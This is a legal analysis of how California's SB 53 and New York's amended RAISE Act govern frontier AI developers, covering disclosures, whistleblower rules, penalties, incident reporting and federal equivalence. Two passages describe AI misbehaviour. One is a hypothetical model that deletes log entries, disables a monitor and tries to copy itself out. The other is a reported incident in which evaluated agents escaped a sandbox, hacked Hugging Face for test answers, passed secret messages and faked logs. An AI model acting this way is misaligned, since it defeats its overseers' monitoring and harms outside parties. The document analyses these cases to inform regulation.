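A large frontier developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework for that model.

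A developer that already publishes system cards can use one card for both states if the card contains every required item. The simple items are worth checking, because a technical document about dangerous capabilities might well omit a list of supported languages. Lawyers' summaries are not a safe checklist. Morrison Foerster's list of the basic contents, for example, leaves out languages, kinds of output and restrictions on use, which are all in the statute.

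A more serious error in Gluck's chart is the suggestion that the public report must summarise assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models. Under both statutes, those summaries go to the state confidentially, so a developer that relied on the chart might publish material it could lawfully keep private.

The developer has some influence over when a new report is due, because its framework must explain how it decides that a modification is substantial. If it uses a single framework, the same test applies in both states. Suppose the company in the example releases its model in November 2026 and a substantially modified version in February 2027. The November release needs a report under SB 53 only. The February release needs one under both laws, and the same document satisfies both. New York's duty arises when a company deploys a model, so a model released before January 2027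 and not substantially modified since does not need a New York report.

Both states let developers redact these public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Because the rules are the same, a developer can publish one redacted version and keep one archive.

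Both laws also forbid a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their framework. These rules do not apply to statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. They cover more than the required documents, so a developer could break them in an executive's interview or a blog post. A developer can use the same check of such statements against its framework for both states.

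### New York's disclosure statement and fee

From January, each large frontier developer with a model in New York must have a disclosure statement on file with DIGIT. The New York State Senate's text requires the company to give its legal and business names, its main address, the address of each New York office, the details of three contacts, and information about its owners.

A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it, including people who hold their stake through another company or a trust. The list must also include anyone who held such a stake in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more.

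Read literally, the rules for private and listed companies both apply to a wholly owned subsidiary of a listed company. The private-company rule applies if either the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, and such a subsidiary is privately held even though its parent is listed. A cautious developer would ask DIGIT which list it wants.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially. Private AI companies that often raise money may have to file much more frequently. If a funding round takes an investor from 4% to 6%, the investor joins the list, and the company should probably file a new statement.

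DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact people's details. The act does not require the office to publish the ownership lists, but it does not clearly keep them secret either. The act's exemption from the freedom of information law does not mention disclosure statements, so if a journalist asked for an ownership list, the state would have to find an exemption in the general law to withhold it.

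The fee is a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering the act, but the act does not specify what the shares depend on. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and only two companies pay, one with revenue of $520 million and the other with $400 billion. The smaller company would pay $5 million if they split the cost equally, but about $13,000 if they split it by revenue. The actual budget and number of companies will differ, but the method matters most to developers just above the $500 million threshold.

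After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. The daily fine is small for a company of this size, since ignoring the duty for a year would cost $365,000. DIGIT can also charge an amount equal to any fees the company owes.

The company might also face a penalty larger than the $1,000 daily fine. The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to transmit a document that the act requires, and a disclosure statement arguably qualifies. Under the act, the daily fine is in addition to any other penalty, so the company could owe both.

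None of this work duplicates a California requirement, and it does very little to make a model safer. It does give the regulator emergency contacts and information about who owns the company. New York could have asked for the contacts without the ownership history, and the five-year list of former owners is particularly hard to connect to catastrophic risk.

### California's protections for employees who report dangers

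SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that protects some employees of frontier developers. In AGORA's copy of the act, most of these protections apply only to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but a salesperson who overheard something alarming would not. Gluck's chart also mentions contractors, but the definition refers only to employees.

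The protection applies when an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The employee can report this to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract or policy to prevent the report, so its confidentiality agreements need an exception for such reports. The protection does not cover reports to journalists or regulators in other states, so an employee who goes to New York's DIGIT would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

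The chapter is broader than the rest of SB 53 in one respect, because its definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models, not just frontier models. Someone who works for a frontier developer can therefore be protected when reporting a danger from one of its smaller models, even though the developer does not have to publish a transparency report for that model.

Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice in each workplace at all times and give an equivalent notice to new employees and, periodically, to remote ones. Or it can send a written notice at least once a year and make sure that each covered employee receives and acknowledges it.

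A large frontier developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the company to send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. The channel therefore has to let the company reply without learning who the person is, which an ordinary email address would not do. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom that report accuses of wrongdoing.

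Employees can enforce these rights in court themselves. An employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons even without the report. To meet this demanding standard, a company that dismisses a researcher two weeks after a report and blames poor performance will need good records of the problem from before the report. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and a successful employee can recover reasonable legal fees.

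New York's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report public dangers, but developers there do not have to create an anonymous channel or send notices about AI risks. It is also unclear whether the California chapter covers a researcher who works in a New York office, because California laws are presumed not to apply outside the state. The simplest solution is to give the same notice to safety staff everywhere and open the channel to all of them. This takes little extra work once the California system exists, and a company would presumably want to hear about a dangerous model wherever the employee works.

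### Penalties

Both states base the penalty on how serious the violation was. Three violations could cost at most $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, where the maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A developer can break both laws with the same failure, and neither statute reduces the penalty for a company that has already paid the other state. If a large developer released three models without transparency reports, the combined maximum penalty would be $10 million. That is about 2% of the example company's $520 million in group revenue, and a trivial amount for the largest technology companies.

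The New York figure depends on the second and third violations counting as "subsequent" even if the attorney general brings all three in one lawsuit. The act does not settle this. A company could argue that a violation is subsequent only if it happens after a court has penalised an earlier one, which would reduce New York's maximum in this example to $3 million. The statutes also do not specify how to count violations when, for instance, a company repeats the same misleading claim in five interviews.

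Without its affiliate, the company in the example would have $480 million in revenue, and neither state's penalty clause would apply to it, because both cover only large frontier developers. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements. DWT lists New York's penalties among the provisions for all frontier developers, which could lead a smaller company to think the penalties apply to it. Under California's employee protections, however, a covered employee can sue a frontier developer of any size.

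Gluck's chart also says that New York's attorney general can seek injunctive relief, a court order requiring a company to do something or stop doing it. Section 1427, which the chart cites, has no such provision, and the claim may be left over from the June 2025 bill. The chart also describes a "demonstrable evidence" test for incidents that appears in the June bill but not in the rewrite.

The attorney general may still be able to get an injunction under New York's Executive Law, because section 1424 of the act preserves remedies under other laws. The Executive Law has long allowed the attorney general to ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in a business. A developer that kept operating a model in the state without filing a disclosure statement might give the attorney general grounds to use that power, though a single late transparency report probably would not. The power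 applies to businesses of any size, so it may be the attorney general's best option against a smaller frontier developer that repeatedly ignores its duties.

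## Reporting a safety incident in both states

California and New York define a critical safety incident identically but set different deadlines for reporting one. Every frontier developer must report these incidents, although the attorneys general can seek penalties under these laws only from large developers. A developer can plan its framework and transparency reports months ahead, but an incident happens without warning, and the developer has to decide whether it must be reported while still finding out what happened.

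### The four kinds of incident

AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act define a safety incident in the same words, apart from the numbering. Both definitions cover unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk and a model's deception of its developer.

Stolen weights and loss of control are reportable only if someone is injured, though one injury is enough and it need not be serious. If thieves copy a model's weights in March and use them in an attack that injures a person in July, the company has nothing to report under this category until July, even if it discovered the theft the day it happened.

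The wording on catastrophic harm, which refers to a catastrophic risk that has materialised, is less clear. Suppose a model gives expert help to someone who releases a chemical weapon in a crowded station, but the device mostly fails and three people die. On one reading, the risk has not materialised until the harm passes the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. On the other, the three deaths came from a catastrophic risk, so the company must report them. The second reading seems better because the definition refers to "harm" without repeating the numbers, and because it would be odd for a safety law not to cover an attack that nearly killed many more people.

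Besides keeping the "demonstrable evidence" test from the June 2025 bill, Gluck's chart departs from both statutes in three ways in this definition. It adds "loss of property" to the harms that make a loss of control reportable, replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model" in two places and leaves out the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception. Under the statutes, property damage matters only through the definition of catastrophic risk, which has a $1 billion threshold. A company that relied on the chart would think it had to report a loss of control that destroyed a customer's files, but the statutes require no report for that alone.

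California also encourages developers to voluntarily report incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold. New York left that sentence out of its law.

### When the deadlines start

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. New York's period can also start earlier, making the difference larger.

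In New York, the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The earlier moment should count, because reading "or" to let a company choose the later one would make the reasonable-belief test pointless. The test also depends on the facts the company has learned, so a manager cannot postpone the deadline by refusing to sign off on the obvious conclusion. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies to apply the test while still investigating, and not to assume they can wait for final confirmation.

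California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a term that SB 53 does not define. A company could argue that it discovers an incident only when its investigation confirms one. The attorney general could reply that the company discovered it when it had the evidence, whatever its investigators had concluded. The company's argument is more plausible in California than in New York, because SB 53 has no reasonable-belief test.

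Both states require notice within 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent, but that notice doesn't have to go to Cal OES or DIGIT. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that, according to DIGIT's official page, the emergency notice does not replace the 72-hour report. California's statute has the same structure as New York's, with the ordinary deadline "subject to" the emergency rule. A company could try to argue in California that telling the police was enough, but sending Cal OES a short report is much cheaper than litigating the point.

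### A worked example

At 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer at a frontier developer finds gaps in the activity logs of a model the company uses internally. She suspects the model deleted entries to hide what it was doing. At 15:00 on Tuesday, her colleagues recover some of the missing entries, which show the model disabling a monitor and trying to copy itself to an outside server. At 9:00 on Sunday 7 March, the investigation confirms that the model deceived the company and that its conduct meets the rest of the definition.

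| If the period starts at | New York report due | California report due |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9:00 (suspicion) | Thursday 4 March, 9:00 | Tuesday 16 March |
| Tuesday 2 March, 15:00 (recovered logs) | Friday 5 March, 15:00 | Wednesday 17 March |
| Sunday 7 March, 9:00 (confirmation) | Wednesday 10 March, 9:00 | Monday 22 March |

New York's deadline depends on how much the engineer knew on Monday. If she had seen only gaps in the log, which can have innocent causes, she probably did not have a reasonable belief until Tuesday afternoon, and the report is due on Friday. If she could already see the model's own commands deleting the entries and disabling the monitor, the 72 hours may have started on Monday, and the report is due on Thursday morning. The company would have great difficulty defending a deadline of the following Wednesday, counted from the end of the investigation,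 because it had strong evidence five days earlier.

In California, the company can reasonably argue that its deadline is 22 March, if discovery means confirmation. A cautious lawyer would count from Monday and file by 16 March.

Now suppose that at 18:00 on Tuesday the team learns that the model still has access to a hospital's equipment and could injure patients. The company must alert an appropriate authority by 18:00 on Wednesday. It must still report to DIGIT by Thursday or Friday, and should also report to Cal OES.

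### Why a company would use New York's deadline everywhere

The company in the example could send its California report more than two weeks after its New York report, but it has little reason to wait. Both states ask for the same four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Once the company has written this for DIGIT, sending it to Cal OES takes almost no extra work.

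Waiting is also risky. If the company tells DIGIT on Friday that it reasonably believes an incident occurred, it will struggle to persuade California's attorney general that it did not discover the incident until Sunday. DIGIT may pass the report to other government bodies, and the act does not limit these to New York, so Cal OES could learn about the incident from DIGIT before the company reports it.

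The drawback is that California also gets an early report, and early reports will often be incomplete. By Friday the company may not know how long the deception lasted or whether the model succeeded in copying itself. The company would also have to explain why the event qualifies, which for deception means judging whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. Engineers who are still trying to contain the model would have to help lawyers make that judgment.

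Some early reports will be wrong. Suppose the company reports on Friday and learns the next week that the recovered entries came from another team's security exercise. If it had waited, it would not have had to report to California, but now two governments have a report of an incident that never happened. Both states allow a developer to amend its report, but neither requires it. The good-faith exception to the ban on misleading statements should protect an honest mistake.

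Lawyers will worry that an engineer's hurried sentence in the report could become evidence that the company broke its own framework. DIGIT must consider sending the report to New York's attorney general, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, as the National Law Review notes. The false alarms also take up regulators' time, and DIGIT is still a small office. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Hochul appointed its first full-time employee in September 2026, with more staff due to follow.

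A company could compromise by filing with DIGIT within 72 hours and taking up to 15 days from its first suspicion to file in California. It would avoid some mistaken California reports but have to manage two deadlines during an emergency. Most companies will probably prefer to file once, especially if the incident looks serious. New York's reporting duty has not yet taken effect, so there is no record of how often these early reports are wrong.

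Whichever approach it takes, the company should keep a record of when it learned each fact, who assessed it and when they decided whether to report. The National Law Review recommends keeping such a record and rehearsing with a simulated incident. In the example, the record would show whether the engineer had evidence on Monday or only a suspicion, and so whether a report on Friday morning was late.

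### Who receives the reports and who can see them

In California, developers submit reports through a secure portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. New York opened a portal on 10 November 2026, through which developers will report to DIGIT. Members of the public can report suspected incidents in both states, so a company attacked by another developer's model can report the attack without waiting for the developer to do so. The agencies must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

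Both states exempt developers' incident reports from their freedom of information laws, so a journalist cannot get a copy by asking for one. The states differ more on which parts of government can see them:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Possible recipients | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities, at DIGIT's discretion |
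| Role of the attorney general | May also pass reports on | DIGIT must consider sending reports to the attorney general |
| Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security | The state must "strongly consider" the risks before sharing | DIGIT "may consider" the risks |

New York's rules give a company less protection. DIGIT can send a report to almost any public body and does not have to weigh the company's trade secrets first. Under the act, the exemption still applies when DIGIT shares a report, but New York cannot control how another state or a federal agency answers a request under its own disclosure law. California's exemption covers reports submitted to Cal OES, and a copy that DIGIT sent to a different California agency might not qualify. A company with sensitive technical details should therefore include only what the form requires in its initial report.

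New York can share a report with California more easily than California can share one with New York. SB 53's list of recipients does not mention other states, and "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own. If a developer reported only to Cal OES, Cal OES might never pass the report on to DIGIT.

The agencies must also produce annual reports with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Cal OES's duty starts on 1 January 2027 and DIGIT's starts a year later. So few companies train frontier models that readers may still be able to identify them. If a year's report describes a single incident, and only one company had a well-known failure that year, readers will guess which company it was.

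### Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send both agencies a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A company may use a model for months before releasing it, and no transparency report is due during that time. The summaries let the agencies learn about those risks before the public does, even if nothing has gone wrong.

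Both states require a summary every three months by default. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES in writing, but in New York it has to request one and DIGIT has to agree. A developer that has told Cal OES it will report twice a year may therefore not be able to use the same schedule in New York.

New York's Department of Financial Services has issued guidance that sets the filing date at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review. For 2027, that gives these dates:

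| Quarter | Summary due |
|---|---|
| January to March | 30 April 2027 |
| April to June | 30 July 2027 |
| July to September | 30 October 2027 |
| October to December | 30 January 2028 |

The simplest solution is for a company to tell Cal OES that it will follow New York's dates, and to send both agencies the same document. The act was not in effect during the last quarter of 2026, so a summary for that quarter is probably not due in January 2027, but the company should ask DIGIT whether it expects one.

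WRFA describes the filings as quarterly assessments, which overstates the duty. The statutes require a summary of "any assessment", but neither requires a new assessment each quarter. A developer that assessed its internal models in February and carried out no assessments in the spring might have nothing to summarise in July. But it must also follow its own framework, so if it has committed there to quarterly assessments, skipping one would be a violation.

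The confidentiality rules are slightly stricter in California. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, while DIGIT must take "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to authorised staff. New York's freedom of information exemption for these summaries also contains the mistaken cross-reference to section 1421, so developers have more reason to want DIGIT to confirm in a rule that the summaries are exempt.

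### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports OpenAI's explanation that it was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. OpenAI said the agents escaped the isolated test environment and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

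California's reporting duty was in force at the time, but the amended RAISE Act's was not. New York has copied California's definition of a safety incident, so the same question about whether a report is required will arise there if something similar happens after January. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026). He was probably right about three of the four kinds of incident, assuming the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

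The category for stolen or altered weights does not apply, whether or not the agents gained access to any weights, because no known death or bodily injury resulted. Loss of control also requires an injury, so it does not apply either, although the agents clearly did things that OpenAI had not authorised. If the definition included loss of property, as Gluck's chart suggests, this would be a much closer question.

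Catastrophic harm is a little harder to rule out. The conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk includes an unsupervised cyberattack and evading a developer's control. Data counts as property because both laws include intangible property, and KQED reported at the time that it was unclear whether the intruders had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. But no public account describes damage anywhere near $1 billion. On the broader reading of "materialised", a smaller loss could be enough if it came from a foreseeable risk of a billion-dollar loss, but the known facts do not show that OpenAI's test created such a risk.

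The deception category is the difficult one, and it requires no injury. KQED leaves it out when it describes reportable incidents as those that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log is a deceptive technique by any ordinary standard. It would count if the agents did it to defeat OpenAI's controls or monitoring. If they did it only to get a better score, OpenAI could argue that they were cheating on the test and not subverting its oversight.

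OpenAI could also cite the exception for evaluations, but it probably doesn't apply. The exception covers only the deception category, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, and only when the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking. KQED describes SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes all reportable incidents as happening outside an evaluation, but the exception in the statute is narrower than either description.

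The best argument for OpenAI is that hacking and deception overlap. A company that removes a model's safeguards and tells it to hack might expect it to conceal its activity, as a good hacker would. But that shows only that deception was a likely side effect, not that OpenAI designed the test to produce it. The agents also went beyond the test environment and into another company's systems. A broad reading of the exception would excuse many of the failures developers are most likely to discover, since they look for dangerous behaviour mainly by running evaluations.

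The last requirement is that the manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident arguably meets it because the agents hid their activity while escaping control and attacking a real company, and both kinds of conduct appear in the definition of catastrophic risk. Models that can do this to Hugging Face might do it to a hospital or a power company. OpenAI's strongest defence is that the agents were apparently after test answers, and that breaking into one company does not show a material increase in the risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. Neither statute specifies how large an increase is material, so a reasonable regulator could decide either way.

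Snow may also have answered on incomplete evidence, because he spoke on 10 August and METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published their findings later that month. Their investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. After the findings came out, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why faked logs fall outside the deception category.

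The June 2025 New York bill would have made this easier. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the bill's safety incidents included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and a model escaping its test environment looks very much like such a failure. The state would still have needed demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it would not have had to find either an injury or deception aimed at the developer.

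One sensible reason for a narrow definition is that a regulator that receives a report of every failed test may overlook the important ones. But the Hugging Face intrusion was not an ordinary failed test. AGORA's copy of SB 53 includes the legislature's finding that incident reports let the state respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. A model that escapes and attacks another company has shown such a capability, yet three of the four categories apply only after harm occurs. In New York, DIGIT could clarify the deception category through rulemaking.

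No report to Cal OES about the intrusion is publicly known. KQED notes that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but this does not establish whether it filed anything under SB 53. OpenAI might have reported the intrusion voluntarily or described it in a summary of risks from internal use, but both kinds of document are confidential, so the public would not necessarily know. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the intrusion.

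## Using a federal standard in place of state incident reporting

If the federal government also starts requiring incident reports, a developer might have to report the same event to Cal OES, DIGIT and a federal agency. Both state laws have an equivalence clause that lets a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own. The clause applies only to incident reports, and only after the state agency has officially designated the federal standard.

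### How New York's clause works

Under subdivisions 8 to 10 of section 1422 in the New York State Senate's text, DIGIT may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" New York's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal text doesn't have to require reports to New York.

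A developer that wants to use the designated standard declares this to DIGIT. It then counts as complying with New York's reporting rule to the extent that it meets the federal one. The developer must send DIGIT a copy of every incident report the federal standard requires, at the same time as it sends the original to federal authorities. This arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or DIGIT revokes the regulation, which DIGIT must do if the federal text no longer meets the conditions.

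A developer that makes the declaration and then fails the federal standard violates New York law. Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance that incidents be reported within 48 hours, DIGIT designates it, and a developer declares that it will follow the guidance. The developer has good reason to believe at 15:00 on a Tuesday that an incident has occurred, and it files its report at 10:00 on Friday, 67 hours later. The report would have met New York's ordinary 72-hour deadline, but it misses the 48-hour deadline. The developer has therefore broken state law, even though missing the federal deadline may carry no federal penalty.

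The penalty the developer would face is less clear. The attorney general can seek one when a large developer fails to report an incident as section 1422 requires. A late report under the federal standard probably qualifies, because the clause on federal standards is part of that section. But a federal standard might also require something New York doesn't, such as an analysis of the causes two months later. Skipping that analysis would violate the act, though it does not obviously match any of the failures the act lists as grounds for a penalty.

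A federal agency can also withdraw a guidance document quickly. If it did, the developer would be relying on a withdrawn standard until DIGIT revoked its regulation. A careful developer would go back to reporting under New York's own rule on the day of the withdrawal.

### How SB 53's clause compares

CounselStack, a legal research site, reproduces the matching clause in SB 53, which is section 22757.13(h) to (j) of California's Business and Professions Code. New York copied most of it:

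| | Amended RAISE Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who designates** | DIGIT may, by regulation | Cal OES may, by regulation |
| **What it can designate** | A federal law, regulation or guidance document | Same |
| **Test for the federal text** | Incident reporting substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, subdivision 3 of section 1422 | Incident reporting substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, section 22757.13 |
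| **Purpose of the federal text** | To assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk | Same |
| **What the developer does first** | Declares its intent to DIGIT | Declares its intent to Cal OES |
| **What the developer then satisfies** | Subdivision 3 only | The whole section |
| **Copies of federal reports** | To DIGIT, at the same time as to federal authorities | No duty |
| **Failing the federal standard** | Violates the state law | Same |
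| **If the federal text stops qualifying** | DIGIT must revoke the designation | Cal OES must revoke the designation |

The only duty California's section places on developers is to report incidents, so a clause covering the whole section is not as broad as it looks. New York's reporting section also covers the quarterly summaries, so if its drafters had copied California's words "this section", a developer following a federal incident standard could have stopped sending those summaries.

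New York's duty to send copies, which SB 53 lacks, is the difference that matters in practice. Cooley describes this duty but still says that New York's mechanism mirrors California's. The forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that a developer using a designated federal standard would not have to report to Cal OES at all. Cal OES would depend on the federal agency to tell it about the incident. Its annual report covers only incidents it has reviewed, so the report could omit a serious one. California would also struggle to discover that a developer had missed the federal deadline, even though missing it violates SB 53.

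New York avoids this because DIGIT gets the report when the federal government does. The copy should also be exempt from the state's freedom of information law, since the developer submits it under section 1422. But the clause has no exception for federal reports that contain classified information, which a developer could not lawfully send to DIGIT. Such a developer might have to withdraw its declaration and use the state's ordinary form, leaving out the classified details.

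### What the clause does not cover

A developer that uses a federal standard in place of incident reporting in both states still has to publish its framework and transparency reports and send both agencies its quarterly summaries. It must also file New York's disclosure statement, pay the fee and follow California's whistleblower rules.

Section 1429 lets DIGIT consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident. The equivalence clause replaces only the basic reporting rule in subdivision 3, so a developer that had chosen the federal standard would still have to file any follow-up report DIGIT required under section 1429.

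The two agencies also decide separately, so Cal OES could designate a federal rule that DIGIT rejects, or each could designate a different federal document. A developer might then follow a federal standard for California and New York's own rule for New York. In that case, the clause would eliminate only one reporting system, though it was meant to reduce their number.

### Which federal texts could qualify

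Neither statute names a qualifying federal document, so the clause has no effect until an agency adopts a regulation. Before a company stops reporting directly to the state, it should check which federal document that regulation designates.

Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions one possible starting point, an executive order that sets up a voluntary federal regime for frontier models. A voluntary regime could qualify, because both clauses accept guidance that merely "states" standards, but the order or a document issued under it would have to set standards for reporting critical safety incidents. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency also decides how much training compute brings a model within the regime. If the director chose a figure above 10^26, the state laws would cover some models that the federal regime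 did not, and the developers of those models would still have to report to the states.

The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is closer to New York's rule on timing, with a 72-hour deadline that starts when an organisation reasonably believes a serious cyber incident has occurred. It is otherwise a poor match, because it deals with attacks on the computer systems of critical infrastructure. If an AI model deceived its developer to escape monitoring, that might be a critical safety incident in both states without being a cyber incident under the federal law.

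An agreement between one company and a federal agency would not qualify as a federal standard, because it is not a law, a regulation or a guidance document. This includes the voluntary agreements under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates developers' models. A bill in Congress can't qualify either until it becomes law.

### Whether a federal 15-day deadline would be enough

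If Congress passed a reporting law with California's 15-day deadline, Cal OES could easily designate it, provided the rest of the law matched SB 53. But that deadline would be five times as long as New York's.

The case for accepting a slower federal rule depends on the word "substantially". New York does not require an identical rule, and DIGIT could compare the two systems as a whole. A federal law might require much more detail and cover more incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. On this view, those strengths could make up for slower reporting.

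A 15-day reporting deadline does not seem substantially equivalent to the act's 72-hour deadline, which Cooley calls "significantly shorter." According to the act's findings, timely reports are essential for authorities to learn promptly of risks, and a report on the fifteenth day would not achieve that. The 72-hour deadline was also one of the main provisions the sponsors kept when Hochul replaced their bill. If DIGIT designated a 15-day standard anyway, a court challenge to the regulation would have a good chance of succeeding.

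A smaller gap would be harder to judge. A four-day deadline might well be substantially equivalent to a three-day one, especially if the federal rule covered more incidents. DIGIT would also have to look at when the period starts, because a federal rule could give developers the same 72 hours but start counting only when an investigation confirms the incident. In the example of the model that deleted its logs, that would have delayed the report from Friday to the following Wednesday.

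Subdivision 3 also includes a 24-hour emergency rule, so a federal standard with no emergency deadline would be weaker than New York's requirements even if the ordinary deadlines were the same.

### Illinois's version

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's 72-hour reporting deadline matches New York's, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Section 17 of the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has a similar equivalence clause, headed "Interoperability".

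Like the other two clauses, the Illinois clause accepts only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents, though it differs from them in several other ways. It does not recognise compliance with California's or New York's law, and under section 30 the Illinois duties apply in addition to any others.

Illinois's emergency management agency "shall" designate one or more federal texts, whereas DIGIT and Cal OES "may". But the agency can only designate a text that meets the state's conditions, which are stricter than those in New York and California. The text must provide for assessing, detecting or mitigating catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act, and must require independent audits at least as demanding as the state's. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Dharia, Borgia and Lewis, 2026) identifies the audit condition as what Illinois adds to the California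 and New York requirements. A federal reporting rule without audits could therefore qualify in New York and fail in Illinois, even if it had the same 72-hour deadline.

Illinois treats a developer that meets a designated federal standard as complying with "this Act", not just with the reporting rule, to the extent that it meets the standard. Read broadly, this clause could also excuse the developer from the state's disclosure statement and whistleblower rules. Morrison Foerster reads the clause as covering only the state requirements that correspond to federal ones. That reading is more sensible, because a federal rule on incident reports and audits would not replace the whistleblower protections employees would lose under the broad reading. The words "to the extent" support the narrower reading, but the clause could have been clearer.

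Illinois also does not require copies of federal reports. Under its clause, a developer's compliant status ends when the developer withdraws its declaration, but the clause does not mention the agency withdrawing the designation. The agency must update its guidance if a federal text stops qualifying, but a developer could argue that it keeps its status until it withdraws its declaration.

### What OpenAI asked California to accept

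OpenAI wanted a much broader version of this idea. On 11 August 2025, seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, sent him a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

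The letter's best argument is that states cannot run tests that need sensitive information and national security knowledge, but federal bodies can, so a state that cares about safety should encourage companies to work with those bodies. Lehane also argued that California was considering duties similar to ones in the EU code, and that inconsistent rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" that could slow innovation without improving safety.

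The expertise argument is a good reason for California to use federal test results, but not to let a company that has agreed to federal tests stop publishing a framework or reporting incidents to the state. If CAISI found that a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, Californians would not necessarily learn of it, whereas transparency reports under SB 53 are public.

Under the equivalence clauses, a developer counts as compliant only to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet it violates state law. OpenAI's request, by contrast, depended only on signing a commitment, so a developer that signed the EU code and then ignored part of it could still have claimed to comply with California law. OpenAI may have assumed that European regulators would deal with such a breach, but California would have had no say in whether they did. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a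 blog post by nomadsvagabonds criticising the letter, called the comparison with the EU code a "false equivalence".

SB 53 gave OpenAI very little of what it had asked for. California accepts a federal standard in place of its own requirements only for incident reporting, only if Cal OES has designated the standard, and only while the developer meets it. Signing the EU code has no legal effect under either state's law, although a company can describe its use of the code in its framework.

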